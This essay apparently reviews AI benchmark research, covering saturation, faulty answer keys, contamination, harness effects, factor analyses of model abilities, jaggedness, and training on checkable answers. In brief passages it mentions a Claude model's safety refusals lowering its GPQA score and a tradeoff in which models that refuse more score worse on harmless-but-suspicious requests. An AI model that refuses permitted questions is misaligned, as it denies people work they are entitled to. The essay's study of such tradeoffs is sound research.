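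Humanity's Last Exam may have a similar ceiling. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If the same share were wrong throughout the exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%. But physics makes up only 9% of the exam, and the paper reviewed questions chosen for needing several steps of reasoning, so the error rate elsewhere could be quite different.

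The best scores with tools have barely moved, from 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview to 64.5% for Mythos 5 and 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Bad answer keys alone are unlikely to explain a plateau 19 points below the estimated ceiling. Without tools, scores have continued to rise, from 56.8% for Mythos Preview to 60.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Vellum.

### Leaked questions

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have ended up in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because people so widely use and discuss the code of the projects it draws on, as OpenAI pointed out in a statement that Tessl quotes. Epoch AI also has to prevent cheating during the test, so it cuts off the model's internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

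One way to check for contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from ones reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version. Recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. In either case, models had not yet mastered the task when the original ExploitBench was saturated in September 2026.

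FrontierMath's questions are private, but OpenAI paid for the test and has access to some of them. It could see 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. If that had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of them and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Those 20 may have been easier, and both sets are small, but there is no sign that access inflated the score.

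When test questions leak into training data, models saturate public benchmarks sooner but not private ones, so leaks can change the order. Models passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which is more exposed to leaks, a few months before they did on FrontierMath. Nobody knows how much of that gap would remain if every bug in SWE-bench Verified were new to them.

### Test conditions and targeted training

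The software around a model, or harness, determines what tools the model has and how long it can work. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. The harness can matter even more on other tests. EconoTimes (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup. A better harness helps most on tests that require many steps, so it can change when models master agent tests without changing when they master plain question-and-answer tests.

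Safety filters can also lower a score without any loss of ability. Claude Fable 5's result on GPQA Diamond falls from 93% to 56% if refused questions count as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Such refusals hardly affect saturation dates, because these dates depend on the best score from any developer, and other companies' models had already passed 90%.

Targeted training has a more lasting effect. Ho and colleagues used their curves to predict each model's score on each test. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic trained its models more heavily for programming and Google gave more attention to images.

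The difference was still visible in 2026, this time in mathematics rather than images. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on an index of only mathematics tests and 164 on one of software tests, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Companies master the tests they target sooner, so targeting can change the order unless every company works equally hard on every test. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, both had passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while Fable 5 was still at 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Three months later OpenAI's Astra nearly completed that tier, but it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, almost 8 points below Fable 5.1.

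## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or several

Different companies lead on different tests, but nearly every new model improves on its predecessors at nearly everything. This pattern could come from one general ability or from several separate ones. Statistical estimates of how many separate factors underlie language models' scores range from one to eight.

### One large component

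Benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with every column rescaled to the same average and spread. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, a sum with similar positive weights on every benchmark captures most of the variation, and a single number per model nearly reproduces the whole table. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.

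Researchers report the share of the total variance that each component accounts for. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K. Five unrelated tests give a share of 20%, and five tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 60%. Because the share depends on K as well as r, it is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

In the essay that set out the two views, Burnham ran this analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would have accounted for less than 10%, plus some contribution from chance correlations. All the weights were positive, and the dozen largest ranged only from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier.

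Burnham ran the same analysis on random tables of the same shape to see how large the components would be by chance. Only one other component was larger than that, and only barely. It has positive weights on tests in which a model does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two tests with pictures or video and on FrontierMath's hardest tier. A colleague to whom Burnham showed the list said, "it's Claude." The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

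Burnham considers this slight evidence for the separate-abilities view, because it matches Anthropic's focus on programming agents. The general component may also look larger than it is, because many models had no scores on many of the tests and Burnham estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. These estimates follow the common pattern by design, while the real scores might not.

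### Models released years apart

Epoch AI has also compared pairs of its benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

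Correlations of this size can appear even when the leading models have opposite strengths, so they support the shared-ability view less strongly than they seem to. Suppose six models take two tests, with rank 1 for the lowest score.

| Model | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old model 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Old model 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New model 1 | 4 | 6 |
| New model 2 | 5 | 5 |
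| New model 3 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so rho for all six models is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Among the three new models alone it is −1, because their order on one test is the reverse of their order on the other. The high correlation across all six comes entirely from the gap between the old and new models.

The new models would beat the old ones on both tests whether a single ability had improved or companies had trained the two skills separately, so the correlation of 0.77 is consistent with either explanation. Epoch AI itself warns that models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any benchmark, and one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025. Comparing models of about the same age would be more informative, but few such models have scores on the same tests.

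### Removing the effect of time

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time statistically. He took 19 models with scores on five tests: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores. For each test, he then fitted a straight line to the scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line.

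The average correlation between the five tests was still 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. A model that is good at mathematics for its date also tends to be good at programming for its date. This is better evidence for a shared ability than the raw correlations, but differences in spending could produce the same pattern. In any month, a company with more computing power can train a model that beats a poorer rival's on every test, and a flagship model beats the small, cheap model released alongside it.

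Krakauer also argues that the general component has been weakening. Its share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the next six months. On four of the tests, excluding GPQA Diamond, it fell to 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the decline to companies specializing, especially in models that reason at length. However, the 64% comes from only four models, and he accepts that the data cannot confirm a second component.

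Saturation could also explain the decline. According to the dates given earlier, top models passed 90% on three of those four tests during 2024. Once most models score within a few points of one another, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations regardless of the models' abilities.

Krakauer then removed the general component. The remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24, and he concluded that models trade off some skills against others, such as programming against knowledge. But removing the component would produce most of this negative correlation by itself. The five tests have almost equal weights in the general component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, and five numbers that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they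 vary equally. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), so hard reasoning may be partly separate from routine calculation and coding.

Even a large and lasting general component need not come from a general ability. Psychologists have debated this for human intelligence tests, on which a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests share about 36 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.6 (36/60). With five such tests, the first component accounts for about 68% of the variance, although no general ability exists.

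Thomson's account falls between the two views of AI. Training a widely used skill would raise scores on many tests at once, as in the shared-ability view, but a task that depended on rare skills could lag for years.

### Why studies count from one factor to eight

Many studies use factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that tests share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social judgment.

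The rule for counting factors explains part of the difference. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on a rule that keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue is a factor's variance in units of one test's variance, so a factor with 90% of the variance of five tests has an eigenvalue of 4.5. The eigenvalues for any set of tests average exactly 1, so some are above 1 even when the scores are random numbers.

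The comparison with random tables, which Burnham used, is stricter. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six tests and nine models, a second component had an eigenvalue of 1.49. It passed the first rule but failed the stricter one, because one random table in twenty produced a value above 1.92. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Even the stricter rule can leave the number of factors open to argument. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three are larger than chance would produce.

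The number of factors needed to explain benchmark scores also depends on which tests are included. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more often can improve on HarmBench and get worse on OR-Bench-Hard. This tradeoff would not appear in a study that tested only knowledge and reasoning.

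The number of factors an analysis finds also depends on which models it includes, as Microsoft's ADeLe team points out. If all the models have an ability, or none do, it cannot explain any differences between them, so the analysis will not find it. Basic grammar separated language models from one another a few years ago but no longer does. That number can therefore change when a new generation of models arrives, even if the underlying abilities stay the same.

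Whether a study reports one ability or several also depends on how researchers describe the result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study that found three factors among 29 models: language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modeling and 0.51 with reasoning. Given these correlations, another researcher could reasonably have described the same data as one broad ability with three branches.

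### Abilities that respond to different inputs

What causes each ability to improve may be more informative than the number of factors. If a single ability drove all the scores, anything that raised it, such as a larger model or more training data, would raise them all. Several studies have found that different inputs improve different abilities.

The largest of these studies (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *AI Cartography*) covers more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues tested six possible structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The general factor rose strongly with model size. Larger models also scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, than the general factor alone would predict. Instruction following depended on how developers had tuned the model after pretraining, and some of the tuning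 that improved it was associated with lower scores on a test of reasoning about stories.

These results are uncertain partly because many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The more flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit alone does not show that the factors are real abilities. But *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar split with a different method. Its model had four abilities, and mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning depended more on model size.

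ADeLe, the system of 18 scales, avoids the problem of counting factors by fixing the abilities in advance. A language model rates how much each of 16,108 questions demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher and find the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 on this scale and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would have lowered the 62% to below 40% but left the 4.3 unchanged. Adding new models to the comparison doesn't change the 4.3 either, though it can change a factor or a score on the Epoch index.

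According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning and understanding other people's minds improve most in models that work through a problem step by step. The paper's scales also predict fairly well which questions a model will get right. Given one question that GPT-4o gets right and one that it gets wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time, and 85% of the time for kinds of task it has not seen before. If abilities had nothing in common across tasks, predictions for unfamiliar tasks would be much worse.

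*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* combined these scales into ten groups and followed 21 models over time. Models improved in every group, mostly along a straight line. In the seven groups that allowed a comparison, they overtook a strong 13- or 14-year-old student between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Either view would predict this steady rise. The scales also lack the questions that would provide the most useful evidence. No question is rated above level 5, which the best models have already passed, and all are text only, so ADeLe cannot yet measure the gap between reasoning and seeing.

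### Four axes, with people on the same scale

A single ability scale works badly when it includes people as well as models. In existing measurements, ordinary people score 99.9% on VPCT, a test of simple physics in pictures, while skilled people without the relevant expertise score 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single ability score can reproduce both.

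A version of the Epoch index from September 2026 therefore has four axes. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Each test-taker has four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and each benchmark has a difficulty and four positive weights, w₁ to w₄, that determine how much each ability counts:

score = floor + (1 − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄)))

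The floor is the score expected from guessing. On a four-option exam it is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities add up to the difficulty should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

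The developers compared versions by leaving out each score in turn, checking how much probability each version gave it, and adding up the logarithms. The version with four axes scored about 1,000 points higher than the version with one, with a standard error of 33, and about 190 points higher than the version with three. This is strong evidence that one axis is not enough for people and models together, but weaker evidence about the models alone, because including people was one of the main reasons more axes were needed.

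The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The forecasts in the table extend the recent trend of the best models.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, VPCT | Above average adults, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
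| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had tested them | None |

On these figures, AI overtakes people on different axes at different times, on science well before visual puzzles. Every model since 2023 on the science axis ranks above all the human groups, but that doesn't make the 2023 models better scientists than experts. The benchmarks reward remembering facts from a whole field, and no single expert knows that much.

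The dates are fragile because the scores fill only 6% of the table, about six per test-taker. With so little data, many combinations of abilities and weights fit equally well, and the calculation at first produced two different sets of axes. To get a single set, the developers had to assume that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before it, and that a more expert group of people is at least as good as a less expert one on every axis.

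Some of the forecasts depend largely on the assumption about people. The human data include no scores from domain experts on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define the fluid intelligence axis. Experts rank above skilled generalists on that axis mostly because the developers assumed they would, though a chemist may not be especially good at picture puzzles. The forecast that AI will overtake experts on this axis by spring 2027 is therefore weak evidence about how AI will compare with real experts.

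Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, models were about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks but had not yet reached average adults on fluid intelligence. The estimated dates at which models overtake the human groups shifted by a few months to years. Few human measurements exist for agentic work, so better forecasts would require testing more people on the same tasks.

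### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a simpler way to compare models with people. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, first convert a model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

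The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks, with each z-score limited to between −3 and 3 so that one superhuman result cannot dominate. The index is 0 if the model has the same z-score on every task, even if it is much worse than people at all of them.

Their worked example compares two Gemini models on two tasks, the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest with 15 questions, and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

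| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2, or 1.50 after rounding, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2, or 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved much more on puzzles than on mathematics.

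Morris and colleagues make clear that the example shows how to calculate the index and does not endorse these two benchmarks. Two tasks cannot show whether Gemini became less jagged overall, since the index would have risen on a pair where the gap had widened. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little room to improve on the AIME. A perfect 15 is a z-score of 2.50, so the model could have gained only 0.51 there, compared with up to 2.59 on the puzzles. Any model that got much better at both would have looked less jagged. Even a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, because the puzzles are easier for people and a perfect score on them is less exceptional.

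The human groups also differ. For mathematics, the paper compares the models with students who take the AIME, who are already good at the subject and whom it treats as experts, but for puzzles it compares them with ordinary people. If it used ordinary adults for mathematics too, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 there. The index would then fall from 2.01 to 1.26, and both models would look much more jagged.

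Jaggedness is compatible with the finding that models have only one to three underlying abilities, although the ADeLe team regards the two as inconsistent. Factor analysis compares models with one another, while the jaggedness index compares a model with people. If every company's models were excellent at mathematics and poor at counting overlapping objects, and all improved together, one factor could explain nearly all the differences between them while each remained very jagged by human standards. The models would then master tasks in much the same order whichever company built them, but how hard people find a task would be a poor guide to that order.

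## Training data, checkable answers and the choices of AI developers

If models from different companies master tasks in much the same order, the cause may be something the companies share. They pretrain on largely the same text, they have their models practice on problems with checkable answers, and they compete for the same customers. Each of these factors would produce a different order from the other two.

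### Learning the most common skills first

During pretraining, a model gains more from a skill that improves many of its predictions than from one that improves few. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most useful units first. If every unit helps equally when needed, the most useful are those needed most often. They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, with the kth most common unit needed at a rate proportional to 1/k^(α+1) for some positive α.

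Suppose α is 1, so the frequencies fall as 1/k². Suppose also that each prediction needs exactly one skill and that a model learns a skill after 100 examples. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645, so the most common skill accounts for 1/1.645, or 60.8%, of predictions.

| Skill, by frequency | Predictions that need it | Training examples before the model learns it | Predictions whose skill is still missing |
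|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 160 | 39.2% |
| 2nd | 15.2% | 660 | 24.0% |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 1,480 | 17.3% |
| 5th | 2.4% | 4,110 | 11.0% |
| 10th | 0.6% | 16,450 | 5.8% |
| 20th | 0.15% | 65,800 | 3.0% |

The model acquires each skill suddenly, but its average error falls smoothly. Going from 5 skills to 10, or from 10 to 20, takes four times as much data and roughly halves the error. In general, the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −α/(α+1), and here that exponent is −1/2. A smooth overall trend can therefore hide many abrupt gains on particular tasks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could predict a future ability by estimating how often that ability would help to predict the training text.

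This theory implies that AI masters skills in order of how common they are in text, regardless of how hard people find them. It explains why language models could write passable essays before they could multiply long numbers, because the web has many essays but few worked multiplications. It would also explain why they knew about Alan Turing but not about the label on a Belgian beer.

The direct evidence is mixed. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data containing 500 separate subtasks, the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. But in real language models, predictions of most words improved at several model sizes rather than at one, so either a typical prediction draws on many skills or skills do not come in indivisible units. The researchers call the assumption that skills are indivisible probably their riskiest. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025)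 reports that the theory also usually underestimates how fast errors fall as training continues.

A later paper, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), deliberately varied how often a task appeared in the training data. It mixed natural text with artificial examples of comparing two entities, which made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the data. At every share, the models went through a phase of favoring the entity they had seen more often. They learned the correct method only when the share was above a critical level. This supports the idea of a threshold, but the experiment covered only one narrow task.

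Frequency may not set the order, though. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of models from four families and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. Copying came first, simple changes such as capitalizing a word came fairly early, and translation came later. Two models trained on very different mixtures, one heavy in code and the other in ordinary prose, still had a rank correlation of 0.87. If frequency alone set the order, different mixtures should have produced different orders, unless these basic skills are about equally common in both.

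Another explanation is that some skills depend on others. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires knowing both the "-ing" form and capital letters. Liu and colleagues found that models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19 and before both in three. Agreement between models on the order of tasks dropped substantially when the researchers measured each task against the model's own best score instead of a fixed level. They also counted all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last place, which probably raised the correlations.

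All of this concerns pretraining. Research-level proofs are rare in text, so frequency in the training data is a poor explanation for the mathematical results of 2026. Companies got much of the later progress from a different kind of training.

### Practice with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lets a model practice on problems whose answers a program can mark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used a common version. For each math problem, the model writes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if not. The training procedure then calculates each attempt's advantage:

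advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. It then repeats the process with more problems.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Practice therefore works only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Li and colleagues ran into this difficulty with logic puzzles that models often failed, so they gave partial credit for each correctly filled cell.

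This kind of training doesn't require worked solutions, and for some subjects a program can produce the problems too. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators that create endless new problems in subjects such as algebra and logic, along with programs that check the answers.

### The claim that checkable tasks fall first

Two AI researchers have argued that this kind of training explains the order. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He says a task is easy to check when people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Sudoku meets these conditions. A new diet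 does not, because testing it takes years.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would automate a task was whether a programmer could write down its rules, as with typing and bookkeeping. Now, he argues, it is whether an AI system can practice the task, which requires that the system can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or on what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization."

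The two rules together fit much of the record. Arithmetic has complete rules, so machines mastered it in the 1940s. Chess and Go have clear winners, contest mathematics has answer keys, software has tests, and Lean can check a research proof. According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by March 2026 public models could complete some programming projects that would take people months or years, as long as success was easy to check.

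But part of this fit comes from how people measure progress. Wei points out that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. Benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, so there is no comparable record for hard-to-verify tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares this to searching under a streetlight, and proposes trying models on people's actual work, even though the scoring would be less rigorous.

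### Law, medicine and writing

A fairer test compares mathematics and programming with fields where answers are harder to check. The results support the claim less than its proponents might expect.

GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, about two years before language models reached gold-medal standard in contest mathematics. Both tests have agreed marking schemes. Law probably came first because models were pretrained on a great deal of legal text, even though contest answers are easier to check than legal essays. Legal practice also differs from an exam, because a lawyer may not learn for years whether a contract was well drafted.

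Automatic checkers for law were not very useful in 2025. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had models answer legal questions many times and used other models, trained as verifiers, to choose among the answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the verifiers beat a majority vote for only one model, a small one, and by only about 1.4%. This supports the claim's assumption that law has poor verifiers, but it doesn't show that legal skills have lagged.

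Grading retinal photographs was among the first medical skills AI mastered, and ophthalmologists could supply an agreed grade for each photograph. Deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses has no agreed answer to check against. This contrast supports the claim that AI tends to master tasks with checkable answers earlier, although photographs were also easier to collect than records of good decisions.

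Writing is the clearest exception. No program can judge whether an essay is good, yet fluent prose was one of the first things language models mastered. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a version of the claim that accounts for writing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that AI products caught on first where a person can check the output in seconds, as with chat, pictures and short pieces of code. On this account, paid use depends on how easily the customer can check the work, and a customer can judge a birthday poem at a glance.

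Counting objects in pictures shows that checkable answers aren't enough for models to master a task early. A program can draw 14 overlapping keys and record the count, so it can generate unlimited practice questions with correct answers. The task meets nearly all of Wei's conditions, yet the best models still made mistakes on it in November 2026. Developers may never have thought it worth the trouble, or practice may not help much when the model's vision is at fault.

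### Tasks that become checkable

Checkability also changes over time, which makes it harder to use in a forecast. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models were better at checking solutions than finding them in contest mathematics and Sudoku. Their advantage was smaller on factual questions, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

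Developers are now building checkers for tasks that lacked them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes one for computer tasks, such as those on websites, that agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. Two earlier checkers accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed attempts as successes, while the new one accepts almost none. In *Veritas* (2026), a coding agent writes a separate checker for each task. On one benchmark, Veritas's verdicts scored 0.79 for agreement with the official ones, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the strongest rival method.

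Some tasks may have looked uncheckable only because the models were so bad at them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* followed models as they tried to reproduce an experiment, scoring each attempt on 14 requirements. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed to get the whole experiment right, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so far off that a checker would have given them nearly the same reward, so a forecaster could have wrongly classed the task as uncheckable.

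### What developers pay for

If checkers can be built, the order in which AI masters tasks depends partly on which checkers someone pays for. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes an industry that sells training environments, simulated workplaces where AI can practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that billions of dollars have been spent paying doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. On this account, AI masters a skill soon after training in it becomes worth the money to a company.

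Patel thinks this spending is evidence of weak generalization. People do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. He argues that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, the purchased practice would soon be pointless, so companies that keep buying it must expect models to keep generalizing poorly. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that nobody will build a training program for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and that her job contains hundreds of such small judgments.

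Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the 100-hour student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are more like the 10,000-hour student. He also suspects that developers design training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

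A company might buy direct practice even if its models generalized well, because training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it in every office. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but not for knowledge specific to one workplace. One of his readers objected that a large group of AI agents could identify a gap in their skills, build the practice environment and train on it. Each skill might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it quickly.

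Researchers can measure how much models learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July on a test in which models repeatedly played a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and found little evidence that they improved with experience. This supports Patel, but it is only one game, and a model that plays badly for another reason, such as losing track of the rules, would also fail to improve.

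Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, expects AI's abilities to remain uneven for reasons that money alone may not remove. Besides being hard to check, some tasks depend on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste a project's code into a model, but a colleague of hers who manages grants has to know which of the university's documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. A system built for that job would probably not transfer to another university. Some AI systems, such as those used by the military, also have to withstand people who are trying to make them fail, unlike a scientist's assistant. Some apparently mental work draws on physical experience. Her husband's chemistry laboratory relies on tinkering, with a takeout container taped to one piece of equipment, and she doubts that a model without years of such experience could advise him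 as well as a senior colleague on a video call.

Toner thinks AI is probably improving in many of these areas, but at different speeds, and she does not claim that any of these barriers is permanent. Unlike Patel's, her argument does not depend on models being poor learners, since even a person who learns quickly cannot act on information that nobody has written down.

### Experiments that train one skill and test another

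If companies must pay to train each skill separately, training on one subject should do little to improve performance in others. Researchers have tested this directly on small models since 2025 and have often found a good deal of transfer between subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model only on math problems. One copy practiced solving the problems and received rewards based on checkable answers. Another learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. The scores below are percentages.

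| Test | Before training | After practice on math | After imitation on math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two methods improved the model's mathematics by almost the same amount, and both raised its science score. But imitation made the model worse at programming, medical questions and following instructions. Practice improved science and programming a lot and medical questions a little, and left instruction-following about the same. This is roughly what one would expect if step-by-step reasoning carried over and factual knowledge did not.

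This result complicates the argument from spending. Millidge's point is about paying experts to demonstrate their reasoning, and training models to copy demonstrations transferred less well in this comparison. The practice environments Patel describes train models by trial and error instead.

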